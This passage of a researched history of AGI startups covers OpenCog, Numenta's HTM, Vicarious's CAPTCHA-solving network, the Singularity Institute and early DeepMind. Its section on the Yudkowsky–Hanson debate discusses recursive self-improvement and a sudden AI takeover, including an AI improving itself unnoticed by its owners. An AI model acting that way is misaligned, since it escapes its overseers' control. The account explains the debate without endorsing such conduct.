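! (match &self ($x is a dog) (walk $x))
```

The first two lines go into the Atomspace as facts. The exclamation mark makes the third line run immediately. It looks for entries that fit the pattern "`$x` is a dog", where `$x` can stand for anything, finds Rex, and returns `(walk Rex)`. Because rules and facts are stored in the same form, a program can search for another program's rules and rewrite them. Potapov explained that the system could not do this with reasoning code written in an ordinary language such as Python, because it could not examine that code as knowledge. Goertzel hopes the same property will eventually let Hyperon improve itself. He also wants it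 to run on networks of computers that no single company controls.

Goertzel had once concluded that AGI researchers should resist the temptation to invent a language. Too many, he said, had found after 30 years that they had spent their careers on the language instead of AGI. He thought his team was in a better position because it had already built prototypes in other languages and knew what it needed.

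In 2026 OpenCog's code page listed the Atomspace as active and supported, but put the original inference, attention and evolutionary-search software among its "fossils". The maintainers wrote that these experiments had validated some design ideas but had "turned out to be unworkable". Cognitive synergy was supposed to join these processes together, and they made up much of the 40% that Goertzel had counted. The maintainers were judging the software and not necessarily the ideas, since the Hyperon team planned to write new versions of all three in MeTTa.

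Goertzel and colleagues wrote in 2023 that neither the language models of the time nor anything centred on them would reach human-level AGI, because general intelligence has too many interdependent dimensions for such simple architectures. In September 2026 the AGI Society, which runs the field's annual conference, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, which compared OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with various proposed tests of general intelligence. According to the paper, the model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a program explores unfamiliar environments and has to infer the goal without instructions, and 99.9% with a setup that preserved its reasoning between requests. Since his first book on the mind, Goertzel has defined general intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments.

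## Adaptive AI, Numenta and Vicarious: general AI as a startup

In the decade after Webmind closed, three more startups set out to build general AI. Peter Voss founded Adaptive AI in 2001, Jeff Hawkins founded Numenta in 2005, and Scott Phoenix and Dileep George founded Vicarious in 2010. Each company started from a theory of intelligence that made the problem seem small enough for a few dozen people to solve.

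### An engine on one PC

Voss, an engineer, built a business software company in South Africa and took it public with a staff of 400. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Peter Voss*, he sold it in 1992 and moved to the United States three years later. After some years of studying intelligence, he formed Adaptive AI. Lifeboat Foundation's *Justin Corwin*, a profile of an Adaptive AI programmer, describes the company's aim as developing and selling an effective general intelligence engine, "probably the first".

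In 2002 Voss argued that existing computers were good enough if the design was right. He reduced general intelligence to a few basic abilities, such as recognising patterns, relating them to one another and learning actions from feedback. He saw language, logic and abstract thought as elaborations of these abilities that needed no new mechanisms. So he thought a team could build a system roughly as capable as a clever animal and let it learn the rest. He called working on language or robotics before then "a costly sideshow".

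Voss's program stored what it sensed as lists of feature values, such as an object's colour, size and speed. If a new input was close enough to a stored pattern, the program merged the two by shifting the old pattern slightly towards the new one. It also linked patterns that occurred together or in sequence, so that recognising one made the other easier to recognise. It learned from every input as it arrived, which he thought back-propagation did badly.

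Voss planned to test his system in a two-dimensional virtual world. In one task, it would watch a factory and look more closely when something seemed wrong. In another, a trainer would teach it the names of at least a hundred objects, and in a third, it would explore a maze. Voss granted that other programs had done all of this many times, but he wanted one program to do it without task-specific programming. The prototype ran on a single PC with 512 megabytes of memory and could process several patterns a second against more than a million stored features.

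Voss conceded that reaching human-level capacity would take "very substantial resources", but gave neither a sum nor a year. He explained the lack of competition with a caricature. Of people in AI, 80% don't believe in general intelligence, 80% of the rest think a human-level machine is impossible or very distant, 80% of those who remain work on narrow projects anyway, and 80% of the last group have a poor conceptual framework. That leaves one researcher in 625. Shane Legg, formerly of Webmind, helped him write the essay's comparison with rival projects.

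### The narrow AI trap

By April 2005 the company was moving from prototypes to full-scale development. *Job* (Dienes, 2005), a notice on a futurist mailing list, advertised for a chief technical officer to hire and manage up to 20 or 30 engineers and scientists. The team finished its first engine in 2008 and launched Smart Action, a business that automated customer-service phone calls. The company's only product was now a program that talked to people, although Voss had put off work on language.

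The launch brought in customers, but Voss said the company then focused entirely on their particular problems. Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI* quotes him: "Our AGI research was essentially halted." In Emerj's *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22*, he explained that typing human knowledge into a program is always a quicker and cheaper way to get good results for a customer than making the program better at learning, so each contract pulls engineers away from work on general AI.

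Voss tried to separate general AI research from the commercial business. In 2014 he set up AGI Innovations, with $4 million and a 30-month plan for a new engine, while Smart Action kept selling. He founded a third company, Aigo, in 2017. By his account, a prototype gave several impressive demonstrations in about 2019, but his team then again added hand-written rules for language, logic and business so that it could work in call centres. In *The Secret is Out*, Voss says he knowingly walked into the "Narrow AI Trap". The software company Capacity bought SmartAction in July 2024 (Capacity, 2024), and Voss returned to general AI that autumn or winter.

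His essay, written a little over a year later, describes a team of 12, half of whom write lessons and tests for the system. They had removed the hand-written rules and, on one ordinary computer, taught the engine to use language and reason roughly as well as a three- or four-year-old, all in less than 10 person-years. Voss wanted about 50 more people and expected to reach adult level within 18 to 24 months with that larger team. That comes to between 93 and 124 person-years, less than Lenat's first estimate for copying an encyclopedia into Cyc. In the earlier interview with Emerj, he had mentioned 18 months and three years as possibilities without committing to either.

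The new forecast depends on hiring those people, so it is conditional, like most of Goertzel's. The project did have some money, since Voss says the commercial versions brought in more than $100 million in revenue. But earning revenue from call centres also meant doing call-centre work. The essay reports no test scores for the child-level system, so it is hard to know how far the team has progressed from the level of a four-year-old towards that of an adult.

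### One algorithm for the whole cortex

Hawkins had made his name with the PalmPilot, a handheld computer of the 1990s, and wanted to understand the brain. His theory concerned the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of a mammal's brain, which handles perception, movement and language. Because the neocortex looks much the same all over, Hawkins inferred that every part of it runs the same learning procedure, and that only the input makes one area visual and another auditory. Some evidence supports this, such as the finding that the visual cortex of blind people becomes active when they read Braille.

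If the theory is right, a small team need only work out one circuit and then copy it. *Toward a Universal Cortical Algorithm* (2014) explains that Hawkins's 2004 framework treats the cortex as a hierarchy of regions that learn sequences. While a region predicts its input correctly, it sends a steady signal up the hierarchy, which acts as a name for the sequence. When someone hears a familiar tune, for example, one level registers many notes and a higher level registers a single melody.

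Numenta called its models of this process hierarchical temporal memory, or HTM. In *Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model*, Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins (2015) use two letter sequences, A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y, to explain HTM's sequence memory. The right prediction after C depends on the letter two steps before it, A or X.

The network has 2,048 columns of 32 cells each. Any letter activates about 40 columns, and those columns are the same whatever came before it. The cells inside them record the context:

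1. The first time B follows A, no cell has predicted it, so all 32 cells in each of B's columns fire.
2. In each column, the network picks one cell and strengthens its connections to cells that were active for A.
3. After a few repetitions, A puts those chosen cells into a "predictive" state. When B arrives they fire first and silence their neighbours.
4. B after X goes through the same steps with other cells. C then also gets two sets of cells, one for each history. One set predicts D and the other predicts Y.

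A new connection starts with a strength of 0.21 and gains 0.1 each time it helps make a correct prediction. It carries signals only once its strength passes 0.5, so it needs three correct predictions first. A single letter has 32⁴⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible codes for its context, because each code uses one of 32 cells in each of 40 columns. The network uses no back-propagation and processes each item only once.

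### How well it predicted

Cui and colleagues used HTM to predict New York taxi demand two and a half hours ahead from half-hourly passenger counts. It did about as well as an LSTM, a neural network with a memory for earlier inputs that was then the standard choice for sequences. They had tuned the LSTM by hand and left HTM's settings as they were. When they cut weekday morning traffic in the data by 20% and raised weekday night traffic by 20%, HTM recovered in about two weeks and the LSTM took much longer.

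This was a strength, but the researchers also listed weaknesses. If a random symbol replaced one item in a sequence, HTM lost track of the context and its accuracy fell to about half. It was slightly worse than the LSTM at learning an artificial grammar. They had not yet tried it on speech or video, which are much closer than taxi counts to what a cortex processes.

Struye and Latré, two researchers at the University of Antwerp, then repeated the taxi experiment in *Hierarchical Temporal Memory and Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Prediction* (2020). They thought that Numenta had not tuned the LSTM properly. With more thorough tuning, the LSTM and a simpler relative of it outperformed HTM by over 30% and ran faster. HTM could find the daily and weekly rhythms only if it received the time and date with each count, while the LSTM found them from the counts alone. The parts of each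 system that handled time did not improve its accuracy on these data, and plain networks without memory did equally well or better. The taxi task had therefore never tested the sequence memory that HTM was supposed to take from the cortex.

HTM looked better at spotting anomalies, which became its main commercial use. The program compares the columns it predicted with the columns that became active:

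anomaly score = 1 − (active columns it had predicted ÷ all active columns)

If the program predicted 30 of 40 active columns, the score is 0.25. Because some data are always hard to predict, the program raises an alarm only when its recent scores are far above their usual level. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Analytics*, Ahmad and Purdy (2016) ran it on 58 streams of data, such as server loads and machine temperatures. A perfect detector would score 100 on this test.

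| Detector | Standard score | Score when misses cost more |
|---|---|---|
| HTM | 65.3 | 69.4 |
| Twitter's detector | 47.1 | 53.5 |
| Etsy's Skyline | 35.7 | 44.5 |
| Simple moving threshold | 15.0 | 30.1 |
| Random guesses | 11.0 | 19.5 |

Numenta had designed this benchmark itself. *Anomaly Detection in Predictive Maintenance* (2021) reports a criticism that its scoring rewards detectors too much for avoiding false alarms and lets them miss many real anomalies. That probably doesn't explain HTM's lead, since it also came first when misses were penalised more heavily. Outsiders confirmed that it was competitive. In *No Free Lunch But A Cheaper Supper* (2019), an updated HTM scored 70.1 and lost to the best versions of a newer method. Numenta had a specialised tool comparable to other good ones, but these scores are not evidence for or against the idea that one algorithm underlies all intelligence.

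### Numenta after twenty years

In about 2017, CB Insights surveyed startups working on general AI and put Numenta's funding at $23.6 million. In November 2024 Numenta had 20 employees and was selling ways to make existing AI systems run better. Two months later it moved its brain research into a separate nonprofit, the Thousand Brains Project. The NonProfit Times' *NPO Launched For Neuroscience Sensorimotor* reports that Viviane Clay led it with seven full-time employees and Hawkins became an adviser and board member.

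By then the theory had changed. In the newer version, each small column of cortex is a nearly complete learner that builds models of objects through movement, much as a fingertip learns the shape of a cup by moving over it. Many columns then exchange their results. The project's software, Monty, copies this arrangement, and *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes it as a "simple, first-generation implementation". *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) contains the first measured results, on recognising three-dimensional objects. In a Thousand Brains Project talk in December 2025, Hawkins gave his goals for 2026 as a larger community, a software platform and added capabilities.

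Hawkins pursued the question for longer than most founders could have. But twenty years after Numenta began, the work was back at the first prototype stage and had fewer than ten staff.

### Reading letters by redrawing them

Dileep George worked with Hawkins at Numenta before he and Phoenix founded Vicarious. He also took ideas from the cortex, though his main result was about sight. In 2017 he and his colleagues described the Recursive Cortical Network in the journal *Science*. The program contained a model of how letters produce images, and it read a picture by looking for the letters that could have produced it, whereas an ordinary image-recognition network learns to turn pixels into a label.

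1. The model keeps an object's outline apart from the colour and texture inside it. A striped A and a black A share one outline.
2. The outline is made of small pieces of edge, and each piece can shift a little, so the letter can bend or stretch.
3. Links between neighbouring pieces keep them joined. If ten pieces could each take nine positions independently, there would be about 3.5 billion arrangements, nearly all of them broken lines. The links rule those out.
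4. Pieces combine into larger parts, such as corners, and the parts combine into letters.
5. To read a picture, the program first works upwards from the edges and proposes letters in various places. It then works back down, tracing each proposed letter to check that the edges really support it.
6. Overlapping proposals compete for the same edges, and the program keeps the set of letters that best accounts for the whole picture.

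Step 6 made the Recursive Cortical Network suitable for text CAPTCHAs, the distorted, overlapping letters that websites showed visitors to keep programs out. Security researchers regard such a test as broken if a program can pass it 1% of the time. After training on a few clean examples of each character, the network solved 66.6% of Google's reCAPTCHAs and about 57% of those from Yahoo and PayPal.

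For comparison, George's team trained a conventional deep network on one style of CAPTCHA. It did better, reading 89.9% of the strings correctly, but it needed about 2.3 million training images, made from 79,000 different strings. When the researchers widened the gaps between letters by 15%, a change a person would hardly notice, its accuracy fell to 38.4%. When they widened the gaps by 25%, it fell to 7%.

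The program learned from far fewer examples, and kept working after changes that made its rival fail, because its designers had built in knowledge of what an outline is and how it can bend. That knowledge is useful for letters and other objects with clear edges, but it doesn't help a program follow an argument or plan a journey. Needing less data also mattered less here than it sounds, because a computer can generate distorted text in any quantity.

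### What the investors were told

When Vicarious first announced in 2013 that it could solve CAPTCHAs, it presented this as passing a first Turing test. The next year Phoenix told the *Wall Street Journal* that translating the neocortex into code would give you a computer that thinks like a person but doesn't need food or sleep. The CAPTCHA result was evidence for only one step of that plan, recognizing shapes.

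The pitch attracted prominent investors. CB Insights listed Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman among the backers, and put the total raised at $68 million in about 2017. Not all of them expected a profit. Musk said in 2014 that he had invested mainly to keep an eye on AI. ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious* (2022) reports that Vicarious had raised $250 million by 2022, more than Cyc spent in four decades and far more than Goertzel thought he needed. A shortage of money, at least on the scale the other founders had in mind, can't be the explanation here.

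Vicarious spent its later years on robots. An article it posted on its website in February 2020 called it a robotics-focused startup, and it went on to sell robots as a service. DCVC, a venture firm that first invested in 2014, summarises the company as a provider of robots for stacking pallets and for picking and packing in warehouses, without mentioning general intelligence.

Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, bought Vicarious in April 2022 for an undisclosed price. Phoenix joined Intrinsic with a group of engineers, roboticists and business staff, while George and a smaller group of researchers joined DeepMind. Clark (2022) called the split slightly strange in *Import AI 293*, since Vicarious had spent most of a decade trying to build superintelligence. Ticong, Ekpotu and Abdullahi (2026) report in *Google Brings Robotics Startup Intrinsic In-House to Boost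 AI* that Alphabet moved Intrinsic into Google in March 2026 to connect Intrinsic's factory robots with DeepMind and Gemini, Google's family of large neural networks.

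## The Singularity Institute: a safety group that planned to build general AI itself

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its tax forms gave its mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky, who was 20 and had never attended college, had already written the plan. The institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and argues that nobody should build an AI smarter than people.

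### A deadline set by nanotechnology

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) predicted that nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, would lead to a war that could wipe out humanity. He wanted a superhuman AI because he thought it could prevent this. He expected nanotechnology by about 2010 and AI by about 2020 if nobody intervened, so an AI project had to bring AI forward by ten years. He set its target at 2010, and preferably 2005.

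Yudkowsky called 2010 a deadline and "not the most likely date". When he announced the plan on a mailing list, he also made the target conditional on getting started soon. So the passing of 2010 did not disprove a forecast, unlike the passing of 2007, which disproved one of Lenat's.

The plan depended on a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself. Each version would be better than the last at designing the next. The builders would only have to write a program good enough to take over the design work, not a human-level mind. Yudkowsky counted only Lenat's Eurisko as a real attempt to build a whole artificial mind, and he found it comforting that the field had no long history of failing to build one.

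At first Yudkowsky didn't think a small team could build general AI. He wrote that a true mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding. He also thought earlier AI researchers had planned small projects on weak computers, and so had naturally adopted theories of the mind that promised success with those resources. He planned to give away a programming language, Flare, and an AI framework, Aicore. Companies would use them to write software more cheaply, and a whole industry would improve them until a seed AI was within reach.

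| Funding | What Yudkowsky expected it to pay for |
|---|---|
| $100,000 to start, $300,000 to last three years | One developer on Flare and himself on Aicore |
| About $10 million | Full-time development teams, writers and an office |
| $100 million to $1 billion | Enough to "definitely" reach the Singularity |

He said that even the order of magnitude of these figures was a guess. He thought the institute could probably succeed with a couple of dozen people given unlimited time, but perhaps not by 2010.

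### One person and a cluster of PCs

Within months he had abandoned most of this. In a note added after the institute's founding, he wrote that a private team might build the seed AI in three stages, with fewer resources than he had thought. He credited a better understanding of the problem, which he had set out in a new design document, but no working program had prompted the change.

In January 2001 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that he had worked out how to "build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", meaning a cluster of ordinary PCs. One reason was that he had cut his estimate of the computing power a mind needs by three or four orders of magnitude. He reasoned that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do many things in parallel that a fast chip can do one after another. Even a spreadsheet would need a huge number of processors if each one ran that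 slowly.

His earlier figure for human equivalence was 10¹⁷ operations a second, and the cut would reduce it to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴. A chip of the time performed about 10⁹, so matching a person would still have taken 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A seed AI could have started with fewer, since it would begin below human level.

Another list member asked where the development, funding and staffing plans were. Yudkowsky replied that he had said he thought he knew how to do it, not that he had written it down. The institute still had to get tax-exempt status, finish the design, raise money and find engineers.

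Yudkowsky (2001), in *Milestones for GISAI*, set out the first steps for this design, which he called General Intelligence and Seed AI. The components first had to work separately. Then they had to work together to produce a single thought that the programmers had planned in advance. Several of the later milestones tested whether the program could form concepts:

1. Programmers write the concept "three billiard balls" by hand.
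2. They extend it to cases such as three sets of four balls, and then write a concept of "number".
3. They delete "three billiard balls" and put the program in a simple world where the concept would be useful, to see whether it forms the concept again.
4. The program forms the concept of "number" by itself, which Yudkowsky expected to be extremely difficult.

He guessed that the program might learn tic-tac-toe around the second or third of these steps. Later it would rewrite itself in machine code, and people would teach it until it could improve without them.

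In February 2002 Yudkowsky reported that he had about 250 kilobytes of design notes, roughly the length of a short book, but nothing yet that other people could read. He had not assembled the programming team. The institute began work on Flare in July 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. In April 2003 Yudkowsky was still looking for "extremely bright programmers" and hoped to attract them by writing a book about rationality. The book probably became the series of essays that he later used to start the website LessWrong.

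The institute's resources stayed small. According to *SIAI*, a review of the institute's finances, its grants from 2002 to 2004 went to Yudkowsky for work on AI. In February 2011 the institute told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that it had four full-time employees, earning between $36,000 and $80,000 a year. Building a team to write a Friendly AI was still a future goal.

So nobody tested the design, and the estimates of the resources needed to build it remain as untested as Goertzel's. But those estimates had fallen from an entire industry to one man with a cluster of PCs before anyone had written any of the AI. This is close to the mistake Yudkowsky had seen in earlier researchers, whose theories fitted the resources they had.

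Yudkowsky expected the work to be hard. In July 2001 he wrote that everyone on the team would need deep understanding, and that "the problem will expand as we try to solve it." In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a chapter for the same book as Voss's, Yudkowsky (2002) blamed the failures of AI on the search for one simple principle behind intelligence. He described a mind as many interdependent parts on five levels, from code up to deliberation. He added that AI is always harder than it looks, even after you allow for this, but he had no way to turn that warning into a numerical estimate.

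### From building to safety

The 2000 plan contains little about the goals an AI should have. Yudkowsky wanted whoever understood the AI best to decide, because he thought that person was unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal". He had reasoned that if there was a true morality, a superintelligence would discover it and act on it.

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, took safety much more seriously. He thought the most likely outcome was a single seed AI that improved itself very quickly and gained almost unlimited physical power. The programmers therefore could not rely on restraining it, and had to make it want to stay friendly while it rewrote itself. Because they would make mistakes, it also had to be able to correct the ideas of right and wrong they gave it. Yet he expected this work to take at most a tenth of the programming time for the rest of the AI. Goertzel, then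 at Webmind, called the book the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years.

Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. He thought it would pursue whatever goals its design gave it, and that the programmers might not be able to correct a mistake afterwards. In autobiographical essays in 2008 he called his earlier reasoning folly and wrote that he would have destroyed the world if he had been able to carry out his plans. He now thought the only safe rule was not to proceed until he knew it was safe. He asked readers to treat anything he had written by 2001 as the work of a different person with the same name.

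The mission on the institute's tax forms changed more slowly.

| From | Mission |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Create a Friendly, self-improving AI |
| 2007 | Develop safe, stable, self-modifying AGI and foster a research community |
| 2010 | Develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving AI |
| 2013 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, building one "as necessary" |

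Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained in 2012 why GiveWell had decided not to recommend the institute to donors. The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, who later checked old AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, largely accepted the complaints about its past competence. One embarrassment was the theft of $118,803 by two former employees in 2009. Under Muehlhauser, the institute took its present name in 2013 and concentrated on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

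### Could one project leave the world behind?

In worrying about safety, the institute assumed that one project might suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else. In November and December 2008, Yudkowsky defended this idea against Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, the blog where both wrote.

Yudkowsky pointed out that a human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, but only humans build cities and computers. He concluded that a few design changes can make an enormous difference, and that a small project might find a few such insights into design before anyone else. He thought an AI could then use its intelligence to improve its own design, whereas neither evolution nor human culture had applied intelligence to the design of the brain.

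Yudkowsky compared an AI improving itself to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement lets the AI find k more, the outcome depends on whether k is above 1. When k is 0.9, one improvement leads to about ten in total and then the process stops. When k is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces about 117 improvements, and the next round produces more. AM and Eurisko, which ran out of discoveries, behaved as if k were below 1. Yudkowsky expected a better design to raise k above 1.

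Hanson replied that tools had always helped people make better tools. Occasionally a group of tools improve one another unusually fast, but the rapid improvement normally ends. He counted at most three such cases in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that claims to have found such a group of tools. The company plans to use them secretly to improve one another until it can beat every other company in every industry. An investor would want very strong evidence before believing this, and Hanson thought the same standard should apply to a small AI project.

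Hanson had two further reasons for doubt. He thought that innovations are mostly small and numerous, and that companies copy, buy and sell them, so a leader rarely gets far ahead. He also thought a mind's ability came mostly from what it knew, and he admired Cyc for that reason. He accepted that machine intelligence might make the economy grow far faster than it ever had, but he expected most of the world to grow together.

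Yudkowsky answered that a company has to trade because it can't make everything itself, whereas an AI that rewrites its own code can keep its gains. He added that ideas suited to one AI's design might be useless to another. Their underlying disagreement was about method. Hanson trusted economic models tested on past growth, while Yudkowsky thought those models assumed unchanging human minds. Nobody in 2008 could measure k, so neither could show that the other was wrong.

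In 2017 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued over AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without any human games. In three days it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that simple methods can beat accumulated human knowledge. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against such rapid progress, because the result was more extreme than his own position in the debate. Hanson replied that Go was one game, and that a general intelligence might still need many different tools.

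Language models conflict with parts of both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views. They learned their knowledge from text with one general method, so Hanson was wrong to favour the way Cyc acquired knowledge. He also predicted in 2016 that the deep learning boom would end in a bust. But the models depend on an enormous amount of content, and large competing companies built them, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to a small team with a secret.

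Yudkowsky had expected success to come from understanding. The entry *recursive self improvement* on the AI safety website Alignment Forum groups neural networks with Cyc among the designs for which self-improvement would be harder. In 2023 Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman that OpenAI's GPT-4 had gone further than he had thought the method would. Hanson still thought a sudden takeover needed an unlikely combination of events, including an AI that improved itself enormously without its owners noticing.

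### Safety first, or building first

The institute also supported Goertzel, who rejected its approach to safety. It made him director of research in 2007 and gave a grant to help start OpenCog in 2008, although Yudkowsky had written three years earlier that success by Goertzel's Novamente would kill everyone. Goertzel stepped down in 2010.

That year, after Goertzel published his budget for an AGI toddler, an anonymous reader told him they were glad he lacked the money, because nobody had solved the problem of making such a system friendly. Goertzel answered that it was fanciful to expect a solution from mathematics or philosophy without building AGI systems and experimenting on them. He saw incremental progress on AGI but none on the theory. He also thought other technologies would probably ruin humanity before the theorists finished, unless a benevolent "AGI Nanny" prevented it.

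A commenter objected that the first AGI had to be exactly right, because there would be no second chance. They suggested that researchers could learn by building parts of a system, but should not run it until the theory was complete. They added that experiments could not settle what goals the system should have, and that someone with a nearly finished AGI might not resist switching it on. Goertzel said he had never seen a rigorous argument that one mistake would be fatal, and compared the theory's open problems to those of alchemy.

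They disagreed about whether early systems would fail in ways that people survived and could learn from. If they would, Goertzel's method was ordinary engineering. The commenter's suggestion was weak in practice because it depended on every capable group choosing to wait.

### The call for a halt

In 2001, Yudkowsky thought that stopping AI was practically impossible. Even if the United States and most other countries banned it, he argued, computers would keep getting cheaper until uncooperative states, then smaller groups and finally "a lone hacker in a basement" could build it. A ban would therefore favour the least careful developers. In a later *Scientific American* interview, "AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins", he still doubted that any law could delay AI for long.

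By 2023 he thought the danger was so great that governments had to try, and in *Time* magazine he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. The next year MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of its technical research, which it no longer expected to succeed in time. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued for a halt in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two months later MIRI researchers published a draft international agreement, and MIRI was still calling for a halt in 2026.

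The draft goes far beyond any existing law. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and track the specialised chips they need. The growth of frontier AI had made this more practical than it looked in 2001, because inspectors can count large collections of chips more easily than they can search for small projects in basements. But better methods could let developers do the same training with fewer chips, so the draft would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer.

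## DeepMind and OpenAI: from small research groups to large laboratories

DeepMind and OpenAI, whose work led in part to the large training runs that MIRI wants to stop, were once no bigger than Webmind. DeepMind began in London in 2010 and OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015. Both set out to build AGI, and one of DeepMind's three founders had worked on earlier attempts. But both groups had neural networks learn nearly everything from data or experience, and when this worked, they looked for backers who could pay for much larger networks.

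### An engineer from Webmind

Shane Legg's career links DeepMind to the earlier startups. Stackforce's *Shane Legg*, a copy of his career profile, lists him at Webmind as a senior software engineer from September 1999 to May 2001. In 2002 he spent nine months at "Adaptive Intelligence Inc." in Wellington, New Zealand, which was almost certainly Voss's company, Adaptive A.I. Inc., despite the slightly different name. Podbean's *About Peter Voss* dates that company's founding to December 2001, the month before Legg's job began, and Legg helped with Voss's book chapter the same year.

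Legg then turned to theory. His doctoral thesis, which USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008) summarises, was about AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner devised by his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Legg and Hutter used the same ideas to define intelligence:

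Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent, V is its expected total reward in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates that environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. A chess program scores badly because it earns rewards in very few environments.

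Newell and Goertzel had each listed the mechanisms a mind should have, but this definition does not specify how the agent works internally. Although nobody can calculate the sum, the definition suggests a practical approximation, which is to give one program many different tasks and see how well it does on all of them.

### A forecast for 2025

By the end of 2009, Legg had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025 for about ten years. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he kept 2025 as the most likely year, gave 2028 as his average, and put a 90% chance on AGI arriving between 2018 and 2036. Unlike most of Goertzel's dates, Legg's did not depend on funding for his own project.

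A commenter, Carl Shulman, asked Legg how he could be 90% sure when equally well-informed people, such as the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied. He has hardly changed his forecast since. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that by "minimal AGI" he meant an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected full AGI, which would also be able to do things like develop new scientific theories, three to six years after that.

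Legg's argument about computing power was weaker than his dates. He projected that the fastest supercomputer would reach 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020, which was only about two years early. He also noted that a PC with two good graphics cards could already do about 10¹³, and concluded that "computer power is unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. A PC of that speed would have needed about a thousand years to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

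He did expect faster computers to help people search for algorithms. He also guessed that within ten years, networks that learn in layers would be good enough to serve as the cortex of an AGI. This was a better guess about method than any in the Cyc or OpenCog plans.

### Three people and two graphics cards

In 2012 it was still reasonable to think that a small team could lead the field. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, entered the ImageNet contest from the University of Toronto. Programs in the contest learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. The Toronto network, AlexNet, had 60 million weights and trained for five or six days on two video-game graphics cards that cost about $500 each. Its five best guesses did not include the right label for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

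The three researchers had improved the method, but they also relied on many other people's labour. Fei-Fei Li's group had built ImageNet by paying nearly 49,000 people over the internet to check labels. The Toronto team also reported that its results would improve if it just waited for faster graphics cards and larger datasets. Few founders of the earlier AGI projects could have said the same of their programs, because a faster computer would not have given Cyc, for example, any new assertions.

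That December, Hinton auctioned a company made up of the three researchers, and Google bought it for $44 million. DeepMind, then two years old, joined the bidding but could offer only its own shares, and soon dropped out.

### Seven Atari games

Legg had met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer, at the Gatsby Unit, a neuroscience institute at University College London. They founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Google DeepMind says the original approach combined machine learning, neuroscience, mathematics and other fields. Legg thought each fact about how the brain learns reduced the number of designs an AGI builder had to consider. A good example was evidence that the brain uses a form of reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards.

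DeepMind's first funding came through people connected to the Singularity Institute. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* opens with Hassabis, aged 34, speaking in San Francisco in August 2010 about ways to build general AI. The talk was at the institute's annual conference, and Peter Thiel, one of the institute's largest donors, then invested about £1.4 million in DeepMind. Hassabis has since said that DeepMind was a 20-year project from the beginning, which put success at around 2030.

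DeepMind's first well-known result came in December 2013, when seven of its researchers described a program that learned to play Atari video games. The input was the last four screens, as grids of 84 by 84 grey dots, and a neural network estimated the value of each joystick move, meaning the future score it would lead to. The program learned like this:

1. It usually makes the move with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one, and it stores what happened.
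2. It picks stored moments at random. Suppose that in one of them it had valued moving up at 0.50, scored nothing, and reached a screen where its best move had a value of 0.80.
3. It counts later points as worth slightly less, by a factor of 0.99. The estimate should therefore have been 0 + 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.79.
4. Back-propagation adjusts the weights to bring 0.50 closer to 0.79.

The researchers used the same network design and settings for all seven games and did not give the network the rules. It beat earlier learning programs on six games and an expert human player on three. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, it averaged 168 points against the expert's 31. In Q*bert, which requires longer planning, it scored about 2,000 against the expert's nearly 19,000.

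In 2011 Legg had said he would think AGI was getting close when a machine could learn a really wide range of games from the screen and use what it had learned in one to play another. The Atari program did part of this, but it started from nothing for each game. It therefore showed that one learning method could learn different games, but not that one trained network could.

### Why DeepMind sold

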